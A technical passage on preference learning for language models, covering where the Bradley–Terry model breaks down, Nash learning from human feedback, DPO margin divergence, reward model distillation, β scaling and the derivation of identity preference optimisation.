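The logistic form makes log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, which means the odds multiply. If A beats B with probability 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. If B also beats C with probability 0.9, the odds of A beating C are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. The Thurstone model follows a similar rule with a slightly different curve and predicts 0.995. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice of curve rarely causes problems.

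Additivity can also fail badly when a difference is small but easy to see. Suppose A is the same answer as B with one typo corrected, and 95% of raters prefer A to B. C is a very different answer, and raters are evenly split between B and C. The odds are 19 to 1 and 1 to 1, so under the model A must beat C 95% of the time. But one typo would hardly ever decide a choice between two very different answers, so the true figure might be 51%. No set of scores fits all three probabilities, even though the raters are consistent. The model can only represent a 95% preference as a large difference in score, even when raters agree because the difference is easy to see.

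### Cycles

A single score per response also implies that preferences are transitive. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then A has the highest score and most people must prefer A to C. A population can violate this even when every person in it is perfectly consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three equally common kinds of rater:

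| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Because the preferences are symmetrical across the three responses, the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair, even though each comparison in the data has a two-thirds majority.

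How often this happens with real responses is uncertain. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological studies of intransitive choice, and suggests that the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models, around 70%, may be further evidence that the model is too simple. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, though, because raters disagree with one another. If two raters agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, even a model with the exact probability of every preference would predict only between 73% and 84% of the labels correctly. It would score 73% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair.

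### Raters who differ

When raters disagree, the response with the higher Bradley–Terry score can have the lower average rating, even with only two responses, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A and would rate it 5 out of 7 and B 4, while 40% strongly prefer B and would rate it 7 and A 1. If everyone reliably picks the response they would rate higher, A wins 60% of comparisons, and its Bradley–Terry score is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.4. But A's average rating would be 3.4, compared with 5.2 for B.

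Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a realistic case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users a little but seriously harms the students who needed the information.

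More comparisons would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values A at 0. In the first, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their comparison data are identical, and even unlimited comparisons cannot show which option is better on average.

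The proof assumes that raters always pick the response they value more. If individual choices are noisy, raters choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. In the 60/40 example, suppose each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own ratings as scores. Raters in the majority, who prefer A by one point, pick it only 73% of the time, while those in the minority, who prefer B by six points, pick it 99.8% of the time. A then wins 44% of all comparisons, so the comparisons favour B, as the ratings do.

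Noise recovers only part of the missing information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study raters of this kind, who value responses between 0 and 1 and prefer one valued at u to one valued at u' with probability σ(k(u − u')). A larger k means more consistent choices. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case over populations. If each rater contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

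(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

For k = 5, where a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average utility.

These results do not show that average ratings are the correct target. Averaging ratings treats one person's point as equal to another's, although people use rating scales differently. It also gives more weight to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A developer who trains on comparisons still chooses how to weigh people against each other, usually without noticing.

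### What the fit does when the model is false

Fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss always produces scores, even if no scores can reproduce the preferences. To see what these scores mean, suppose that both responses in every pair are sampled independently from μ, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give any score to any response.

Consider one pair, with true preference probability p(y ≻ y') and score gap Δ = r(y) − r(y'). Its expected loss is

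−p(y ≻ y') log σ(Δ) − (1 − p(y ≻ y')) log σ(−Δ),

and the derivative of this with respect to Δ is simply σ(Δ) − p(y ≻ y'), the predicted probability minus the true one. Raising r(y) changes the gap in every pair that contains y. The derivative of the whole loss with respect to r(y) is therefore proportional to

E_{y'~μ}[ σ(r(y) − r(y')) − p(y ≻ y') ],

where the average is over the opponents y' that y meets. At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

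E_{y'~μ}[ σ(r(y) − r(y')) ] = p(y ≻ μ).

The left-hand side is the model's predicted average win rate for y, and the right-hand side is y's true average win rate. The fitted model gets each response's average right, even though it can get every individual pair wrong. Munos and colleagues prove this for any sampling distribution.

A response with score t has a predicted win rate of G(t) = E_{y'~μ}[σ(t − r(y'))] against opponents drawn from μ. G increases with t, and it is the same function for every response because all responses face the same opponents. Since G(r(y)) = p(y ≻ μ), a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

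Voting theorists know this ranking as the *Borda count*. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival placed below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its win rate against a random rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the equivalence for pairs chosen uniformly at random, and liken reward modelling to an election in which each comparison is a vote for one response over another. They add that voters in a Borda election can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, so raters who want to influence a model have a reason to do the same.

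One of their examples shows how far the ranking can depart from other reasonable ones. For response A, 60% of raters have a utility of 10 and the rest 0. For B, 90% have a utility of 3 and the rest 1. Everyone has a utility of 2 for C. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and it also beats both of the others by a majority. Solving the equations above with all three responses equally common gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, and these predictions:

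| Comparison | True preference probability | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

B comes first because it beats C so often. Its average win rate is 60%, against 57% for A (a response counts as winning half the time against itself). A policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty would always choose B, although most raters prefer A.

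The result also depends on how often C appears in the data. If C makes up a share c of the sampled responses, A's average win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4c, so A ranks first whenever C's share is below 25%. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores depend on the sampling distribution whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the preferences exactly. Training changes that distribution, so once a policy has learned to avoid responses like C, a new reward model fitted to its outputs could reverse the order of A and B.

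The ranking by average win rate depends on the independent sampling assumed above. If strong responses are mostly compared with other strong responses, one that wins 50% of its comparisons can be better than another that wins 70%, as with chess players in different leagues. Real reward models also share parameters across responses and are trained on limited data, so they satisfy the equations only approximately. DPO minimises the same loss with βh in place of the score difference. If the policy can represent any distribution, DPO produces the same ranking, whereas identity preference optimisation explicitly optimises the average win rate.

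### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that they do not need accurate probabilities. To pick the best of several responses, a developer needs only their order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same order. On this view, the logistic curve is convenient but not essential. Sun and colleagues also show that an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry loss. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, and developers can then use its output as the score.

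A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues supports part of this defence. If raters' deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average utility, even if the deviations don't produce a logistic curve. Ordinary rater noise may well come close to meeting these assumptions about the deviations. The Pell Grant example does not, because raters disagree far more about the grant information than about other content.

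The defence drops the assumption about the curve but still relies on a single score. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes that each response has a true utility and that annotators identify the better response more reliably when the gap in utility is larger. If preferences form a cycle, there is no true order to preserve. If raters have different preferences, several orders could count as the true one, and the order given by average win rate is only one of them.

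The order of the rewards is also not enough for training with a KL penalty. Doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged, but it changes the optimal policy exactly as halving β would. A developer can correct this uniform scaling by adjusting β. However, an order-preserving transformation that stretches some gaps more than others changes the trade-off between responses in a way that no single value of β can undo.

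### Preference models without scores

A more radical alternative is a *general preference model*, which gives up the scalar score and estimates p(y ≻ y') directly from a prompt and two responses. Its only built-in constraint is that the probabilities for the two orders add up to one. It can represent cycles and failures of additivity, and with enough data and capacity it learns the true probability for each pair regardless of how often that pair was sampled. With limited data, it is less accurate for pairs unlike those in its training data.

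Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same starting points on the same comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. On reasoning tasks, the general preference model raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.7% at 2 billion parameters, and from 87.8% to 94.8% at 8 billion. On chat and safety, the difference was below two points. These results show that reading two responses together can help, but they are not evidence of cyclic preferences, because every RewardBench pair has a known better response. The improvement may arise only because errors are easier to detect when two solutions are side by side.

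Without scores, "the best response" may not exist, so training needs another aim. *Nash learning from human feedback*, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π'. The aim is the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

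This is a game between two policies whose payoffs always add up to one. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it has a solution, called a *Nash equilibrium*. Because the game is symmetrical, the solution wins at least half the time against every opponent. It may have to mix several responses, as in the three-way cycle, where it chooses A, B and C a third of the time each.

If the group who rank A first, B second and C third grows to 34% and the other two groups shrink to 33% each, A's average win rate becomes slightly higher than the others'. A policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry reward without a KL penalty then always answers A, even though 66% of raters prefer C to A. The Nash policy barely changes, giving A and C 34% each and B 32%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution reflects diverse preferences better and is less sensitive to small changes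 in who the raters are.

In practice the game includes the usual penalty, so that each player also pays β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. The formula for the optimal policy shows what it looks like: the best reply to a fixed opponent π' is the reference policy multiplied by exp(p(y ≻ π')/β) and rescaled. At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself, so

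π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( p(y ≻ π)/β ) / Z(x).

Game theorists call such a solution a *quantal response equilibrium* (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026). The average win rate replaces the reward, as in the Bradley–Terry ranking, but the opponents now come from the policy itself instead of a fixed distribution μ. In the example with A, B and C above, the frequency of C in the training data would no longer matter. With a weak enough penalty, the policy would settle on A, which beats both B and C.

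Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium through a modified form of self-play. At each step, the current policy generates one response and a blend of the current and reference policies generates another. The reward for updating the current policy is the preference model's probability that the first response wins. Munos and colleagues prove that, for policies simple enough to store as a table of probabilities, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

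Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The best Nash-MD variant beat a policy trained with a standard reward model 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play roughly tied with that policy, winning 48.9% of the time, and a policy trained only to beat the reference policy won 14.8% of the time against it. Munos and colleagues do not claim their method is better, since the two approaches relied on different learned models and the settings were not tuned. The 59.8% is also the highest result among several variants.

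The theoretical case is stronger. Gölz and colleagues prove that for large k, Nash learning has a distortion of about k/2, whatever the reference policy and however the pairs are sampled. This matches the lower bound for all methods. The standard two-stage method and DPO have a distortion of at least about k without a limit on the KL divergence. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in k, and it has no bound if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

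A game defined by preference probabilities can't take into account how strongly people prefer an answer, because the probabilities don't include that information. If 60% of people mildly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone chooses consistently, the Nash policy without a penalty always answers A, as does the Bradley–Terry policy. A learned preference model is also only a proxy for what people prefer. Ye and colleagues warn that when a preference model is estimated from a fixed dataset, optimising heavily against it leads the policy to exploit its errors, so dropping the scalar score does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

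## Near-certain preferences and unbounded margins

If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, no finite scores minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. Azar and colleagues argue that this disables the KL penalty in DPO, however large β is. They reason that rewards under the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds, which have no upper limit, so a response that always wins has an infinite optimal margin. They add that in small datasets, many responses appear to always win.

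### Rewards as log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y' equal r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over opponents drawn from μ gives

E_{y'~μ}[ log( p(y ≻ y') / (1 − p(y ≻ y')) ) ] = r(y) − E_{y'~μ}[ r(y') ].

The last term does not depend on y, so maximising the reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the average log-odds of being preferred with the same penalty. DPO has the same optimum, so it also maximises these log-odds under that penalty.

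Log-odds rise steeply near certainty. Against a fixed opponent, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Yet the first increase changes the choice of 100 raters in every 1,000, and the second changes the choice of only 9.

Whether this is a flaw depends on why raters agree. If they choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with the same amount of noise for every pair, log-odds measure quality and a gain of 2.31 is a large improvement. But raters may also agree because a difference is easy to see, such as a corrected typo, in which case log-odds exaggerate its importance.

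### DPO with two responses

Suppose only two responses are possible, y₁ and y₂. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and a share p of raters prefers y₁. The margin is then h = log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), and the expected DPO loss is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh).

Its derivative with respect to h is β(σ(βh) − p). If p is below 1, this is zero at

h = (1/β) log( p/(1 − p) ).

If p = 1, the derivative is −βσ(−βh), which is negative for every h, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss approaches its minimum only as the policy's probability of y₂ goes to zero. The table shows the probability that the optimal policy gives to y₁.

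| Share of raters who prefer y₁ | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 50.3% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 51.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 67% | 51.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Azar and colleagues write that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more deterministic. That is true, but in this example the penalty weakens very gradually until the last row. With β = 10, the policy reaches 99% only if raters disagree less than about once in 10^20 comparisons. The harm here comes from data in which one response wins every time, while preferences that are merely close to certain do little.

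### How small datasets create certainty

Observed preferences of 0 or 1 are common even where people disagree. With one label per pair, they are the only possible values. If 80% of raters prefer y₁, three labels all favour it 51% of the time, and ten labels all favour it 11% of the time. A single label favours the other response 20% of the time, and the optimal DPO policy for that label always gives the less popular response.

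Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Minimising the DPO loss then sends the margin of every pair to infinity for any positive β. The loss is at its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has some positive probability, however small. Some policies that minimise the loss therefore almost never produce a preferred response and put nearly all their probability on text that is absent from the data.

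When responses appear in more than one comparison, the outcome depends on the pattern of wins. Azar and colleagues trained a small policy with three possible responses on a dataset that compared each pair once, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO converged to always choosing A for every β they tried. The only other possible pattern is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each label is just as certain, but the three margins around the cycle must add up to zero, so they can't all grow. The loss is smallest when all three are zero, so the policy stays at the reference.

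In general, margins diverge when the responses can be split into two groups that raters have compared with each other, and one group has never lost to the other. This can happen by chance. If raters are evenly split on every pair among three responses, one label per pair produces a ranking 75% of the time and a cycle 25% of the time, so DPO would usually converge on one response because of noise alone.

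Real preference data rarely contain cycles that would bound the margins, because most responses appear in only one comparison. Half of those responses lose it. Azar and colleagues point out that a policy should stay close to the reference policy where it has so little evidence, but the DPO loss pushes the probability of a response that lost its only comparison towards zero.

### How far training gets

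An infinite margin is a property of the loss's minimum, and real training stops long before reaching it. For a pair with a single label, the derivative has size βσ(−βh), which shrinks as the margin grows. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what this implies for one pair under plain gradient descent. Let c be the learning rate times the squared length of the margin's gradient, and treat it as constant. The margin after t steps then follows

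dh/dt = cβσ(−βh), which gives βh + e^(βh) − 1 = cβ²t.

Once the exponential term dominates, the margin grows only as (1/β) log(cβ²t). Compared with reaching an implied preference of 80%, reaching 99% takes about 23 times as many steps and reaching 99.9% takes about 229 times as many. With β = 0.1, the margins are 13.9 at 80%, 46 at 99% and 69 at 99.9%. In Kruzhilov's runs c was not constant, because the norm of the margin's gradient tended to grow during training while the learning rate fell after a warm-up. But doubling c in this regime adds only about (log 2)/β to the margin.

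Early stopping therefore bounds the margin, and Azar and colleagues accept it as an extra form of regularisation, but it ends training on every pair at the same time. Fisch and colleagues study a simplified policy that ignores word order and find that the probability of the preferred response falls faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early enough to protect similar pairs can leave the policy undertrained on pairs that differ more.

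Another objection is that a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, rather than a separate one for each, so a training step on one pair also changes the margins of others. Suppose ten prompts ask nearly the same question, and each comes with a concise answer and a rambling one. Raters prefer the concise answer for eight prompts and the rambling one for two. If the model can't tell the ten pairs apart, they all have the same margin h, and their average loss is the expected loss from the two-response example with p = 0.8, which has its minimum at a finite margin. The contradictory labels together act as one soft label, even though each is 0 or 1.

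This protection lasts only while the model treats the pairs alike. As Fisch and colleagues note, policies can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of comparisons, so a model that trains on the same data repeatedly may learn each label individually. Kruzhilov's equations for batches of pairs account for how one pair influences another, but the experiments do not isolate contradictory labels. It is still unclear how much such labels restrain the margins in a real training run.

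### The reward model as a hidden regulariser

The two-stage method fits its reward model by minimising the same loss, so unanimous labels also push the reward gaps towards infinity. Azar and colleagues prove that the two-stage method and DPO have the same optimum even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided that finite scores minimise the loss. No finite scores do so when the labels are unanimous, and the two methods can then differ in how far they fall short of the minimum.

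Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage training may be safer because reward models are underfitted in practice, which keeps their scores finite. In the two-response example, suppose the reward model stops at a gap of 3. The optimal policy then has a margin of 3/β and gives y₁ a probability of 95% with β = 1 and 57% with β = 10, so β again controls the distance from the reference. DPO skips the reward model and loses this regularisation. Calandriello and colleagues give the same explanation for why DPO may converge to deterministic policies.

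In this account, the protection comes from underfitting, which a separate reward model doesn't guarantee. Reward models can overfit too, as InstructGPT's did at first. Conversely, a DPO run that stops when βh = 3 ends with the same policy as the two-stage method with a reward gap of 3. A separate reward model still makes the problem easier to manage, because developers can regularise the model and test it on new comparisons before training the policy.

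Fisch and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *reward model distillation*. They first train a reward model, then train the policy on pairs of responses to minimise

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh(y₁, y₂) )².

Distillation sets the target for each margin to the reward gap divided by β, which is finite as long as the rewards are. The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with another reward model as the measure of true quality. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the comparisons, depending on the training set. When it won half of them or fewer, even though the quality measure tended to favour longer summaries, distillation beat both DPO and identity preference optimisation. Identity preference optimisation also sets a finite target for the margin, so finiteness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

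The gain was small on a dataset of helpfulness comparisons that had no artificial bias. The distilled policy beat the starting model 65.6% of the time, and the DPO policy beat it 64.2% of the time. In direct comparisons between the two policies, each won 48.2% and the rest were ties.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain the gap between two-stage training and DPO differently. They begin with unlimited data, where no preference looks unanimous by accident. Which method is better then depends on what the models can represent:

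- If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimal policy, the two-stage method is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better.
- If the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO is at least as good and sometimes better.
- If neither model is adequate but both can represent the same set of rewards, the two methods perform equally well. In other cases either can win.

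Shi and colleagues find that reward models have an advantage over DPO when data is limited. In their task, a response has two tokens, and only k of d features affect the reward for the first token. A reward model has to find those k features, but a policy's probability for the first token must also reflect how good the likely second tokens are, which can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can be as low as order (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about 100 times as large, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. In experiments with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models also outperformed the rewards implied by DPO policies as data became scarcer.

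A simpler learning problem could make two-stage training win even when all scores are finite, so such a win is weak evidence of a hidden regulariser. This doesn't refute the explanation by Azar and colleagues, because Shi and colleagues do not measure whether reward models are underfitted, and the estimators that do so well in their theorems are themselves regularised.

### β as preference scale and as step size

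In the two-stage method, β is the weight of an explicit KL penalty. The DPO loss has no such term, and β appears only in σ(βh), which converts the margin h into a preference probability. The margin needed for a given probability is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β should move the policy further from the reference.

Kruzhilov shows that β also affects the size of the training steps. At the start of training, h = 0 and the derivative of the loss is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step under plain gradient descent. A smaller β increases the target margin but slows the policy's movement towards it.

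To predict the combined effect, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the derivative falls below some threshold ε. The threshold stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including noise, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βh) = ε gives a final margin of

h_stop = (1/β) log( β/ε − 1 ).

If β is below 2ε, the derivative is under the threshold from the start and the policy hardly moves. As β increases past 2ε, the final margin rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6ε and then declines. Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer2. All runs used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate. The table shows some of the results on held-out data.

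| β | Mean margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.02 |

The results have the predicted shape, although Kruzhilov estimated ε from the same runs. They also qualify the claim that β has no effect. To the right of the peak, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference within a fixed amount of training, even though β does not change where the DPO loss has its minimum for a unanimous pair.

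The run with β = 0.0025 also shows that a policy can move very far from the reference while its implied preference remains well short of certainty. A margin of 152 means that the odds of the preferred response grew by a factor of e^152 relative to the reference, yet the implied preference σ(βh) is only 59%.

Because the loss depends only on the product βh, runs with different values of β can reach the same loss with very different policies. Kruzhilov trained the same model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged comparisons, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six epochs, the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, respectively, but the KL divergence per token was 0.81 with β = 0.01 and 0.28 with β = 0.02. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rates were about 49% with β = 0.01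 and 62% with β = 0.02. A developer comparing these runs by DPO loss alone would have missed this difference.

The effect on step size is usually less visible, because developers often train with Adam. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation works well for β between 0.01 and 0.2, a common range for DPO. In runs with a variant of Adam, the policy learned clearly at β = 0.001 but stayed close to the reference at β = 0.000001. Losses still depend only on βh, so Adam does not make them comparable across values of β.

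Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant. The derivative then has size σ(−βh), which starts at one half for every β, and the minimum stays where it was. With plain gradient descent, the change is equivalent to rescaling the learning rate, so it makes tuning easier but does not improve the objective. Eight pairs of runs with learning rates matched this way showed no significant difference in benchmark scores. The rescaled loss still decreases indefinitely as the margin of a unanimous pair grows. Preventing this requires a loss whose minimum is at a finite margin, as in identity preference optimisation.

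## Identity preference optimisation: a finite target for the margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the structure of DPO but replaces its logistic loss with a squared one, which has its minimum at a finite margin. Azar and colleagues derived this loss from an objective written in terms of preference probabilities, so it does not require responses to have scores.

### A family of objectives

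The general objective, called ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimisation), is to maximise

E_{y~π, y'~μ}[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y') ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ is any function from probabilities to real numbers that never decreases. The formulas omit the prompt x, since everything here holds for each prompt separately. The policy in training writes y, its opponent y' comes from the fixed distribution μ, and Ψ sets how much a given chance of winning is worth.

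Averaging over opponents gives each response a value of its own, g(y) = E_{y'~μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))]. The objective then has the same form as the one in the two-stage method, with g in place of the reward, and so does its solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( g(y)/β ) / Z.

If Ψ is the log-odds function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, g equals the Bradley–Terry score up to a constant, and the optimum is the same as DPO's. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so g(y) is the average win rate p(y ≻ μ), and the policy maximises its win rate against μ minus the KL penalty.

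A win rate can't exceed 1, even if raters are unanimous, and this limits how far the optimal policy can move. Suppose μ is the reference policy. The reference policy wins half the time against itself and has a KL divergence of zero, so it scores ½ on the objective. The optimal policy must score at least as much, and its win rate is at most 1, so 1 − β · KL ≥ ½. Its KL divergence is therefore at most 1/(2β), whatever the raters prefer. No such limit exists for log-odds, because a unanimous preference makes g infinite. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which bases one of its safety-training methods on IPO, similarly attributes IPO's resistance to over-optimisation to its bounded reward, which can't dominate the KL term as an unbounded one can. The limit is only useful if β is not too small, since β = 0.01 allows a KL divergence of 50.

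Any bounded Ψ would keep the penalty effective, but the identity also allows an unbiased estimate of Ψ(p) from one label per pair. A label records only a win or a loss, so any number computed from one label takes one of two values, and the average of that number over raters is a straight-line function of p. One label per pair can therefore give an unbiased estimate only if Ψ is a straight line.

### From the objective to a loss

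A developer could maximise the identity objective with reinforcement learning, using the average win rate as the reward. That would require a model to estimate win rates, and new responses at every step. Azar and colleagues avoid both by starting as DPO does. They divide the formula for π_opt(y) by the formula for π_opt(y'), which cancels Z, and take logarithms:

h_opt(y, y') = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) ) / β.

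At the optimum, the margin between any two responses is the difference in their average win rates, divided by β. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no optimal margin is larger than 1/β.

DPO substitutes the margin into the Bradley–Terry model at this stage. IPO instead treats the formula as an equation that the policy should satisfy for every pair, and penalises the squared error:

L(π) = E_{y,y'~μ}[ ( h(y, y') − ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) )/β )² ].

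The optimal policy makes this loss zero. Azar and colleagues prove that no other policy does, provided that μ and π_ref can produce exactly the same responses. They write the policy as a softmax, which gives each response its own free number (a logit), exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. The loss is quadratic in the logits and curves upwards in every direction except one, which adds the same constant to all of them and leaves the policy unchanged, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. This guarantee does not extend to a real language model, which computes its probabilities from shared parameters rather than a separate logit for each response.

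### One label in place of two win rates

The loss L still contains average win rates, which no preference dataset records. Azar and colleagues replace their difference with the observed label I(y, y'), which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise:

E_{y,y'~μ}[ ( h(y, y') − I(y, y')/β )² ].

Replacing the difference between two win rates with the label changes the loss only by a constant that does not depend on the policy. The two quantities can differ for a particular pair, where the label averages p(y ≻ y'). If two responses are equally good, the label averages ½ while the difference in win rates is zero. But these discrepancies cancel over the whole distribution of pairs.

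To see why, expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the terms without h do not involve the policy, so only the products of h with its target matter. Write w(y) for the average win rate p(y ≻ μ) and a(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y') = a(y) − a(y'). The average of w over μ is ½, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Since y and y' are independent draws from μ, the product in the original loss is

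E[ (a(y) − a(y')) · (w(y) − w(y')) ] = 2E[a(y)w(y)] − 2E[a(y)] · ½ = E[ a(y)(2w(y) − 1) ].

For the product with the label, fix y and average over its opponents, which turns I into w(y). Then fix y' and do the same, which turns I into 1 − w(y'). This gives

E[ (a(y) − a(y')) · I(y, y') ] = E[a(y)w(y)] − E[a(y')(1 − w(y'))] = E[ a(y)(2w(y) − 1) ],

which is the same expression.

The proof relies on the margin splitting into a part for each response, and on both responses being independent draws from the same distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) restates the result under the same sampling assumption, and also assumes that μ gives every response nonzero probability. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer violates the sampling assumption because the answers come from different distributions. IPO would still give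 each comparison a finite target, but the policy it learns need not maximise the original objective.

One simplification remains. Every comparison can enter the loss in two orders, as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of h, so with h = h(y_w, y_l) the average over the two orders is

½ [ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²).

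Dropping the constant leaves the loss that developers use:

( h − 1/(2β) )².

Including both orders reduces the variance of the loss. It also explains the factor of ½ in the target, which is the average of the targets for the two orders, 1/β and 0.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter derivation of the same method. It starts by fitting an ordinary reward model to the comparisons, using a squared loss whose target is a fixed gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If that gap is ½, the best-fitting reward is the average win rate plus a constant, with no assumption about the preferences. Replacing the reward gap with βh, as DPO does, then gives IPO. Derived this way, IPO fits a reward for single responses to pairwise labels, as DPO does, but with a different loss. Fitting the reward with DPO's logistic loss also ranks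 responses by average win rate, but stretches the gaps between them.

### How the squared loss acts on a margin

The derivative of the IPO loss with respect to the margin is

2( h − 1/(2β) ).

The derivative of the squared loss with respect to the margin is negative when the margin is below the target and positive when it is above, so gradient descent raises margins that are too small and reduces margins that are too large. The size of the derivative grows in proportion to the distance from the target. The derivative of the DPO loss never changes sign, so DPO never reduces a margin for being too large. Tang and colleagues contrast the upward tail of the squared loss with the tail of the logistic loss, which keeps falling.

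IPO's ability to lower margins that exceed their target matters because training on one pair can push the margin of a similar pair well past its target. IPO then pulls that margin back toward its target the next time the similar pair appears in training.

The same property has a drawback. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a pair with a margin of 10 has the same loss as a pair with a margin of 0, about which the policy has learned nothing. A margin of 10 may be harmless if the rejected response is gibberish, but IPO pushes it down as strongly as it pushes a margin of 0 up. Squaring the distance from the target also gives distant pairs a large influence on each update.

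When raters disagree about a pair, the labels pull in opposite directions and the margin settles between them. If a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, and h is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the expected loss is

p( h − 1/(2β) )² + (1 − p)( h + 1/(2β) )²,

which is smallest at h = (p − ½)/β. An even split gives a margin of zero, and a unanimous preference gives 1/(2β).

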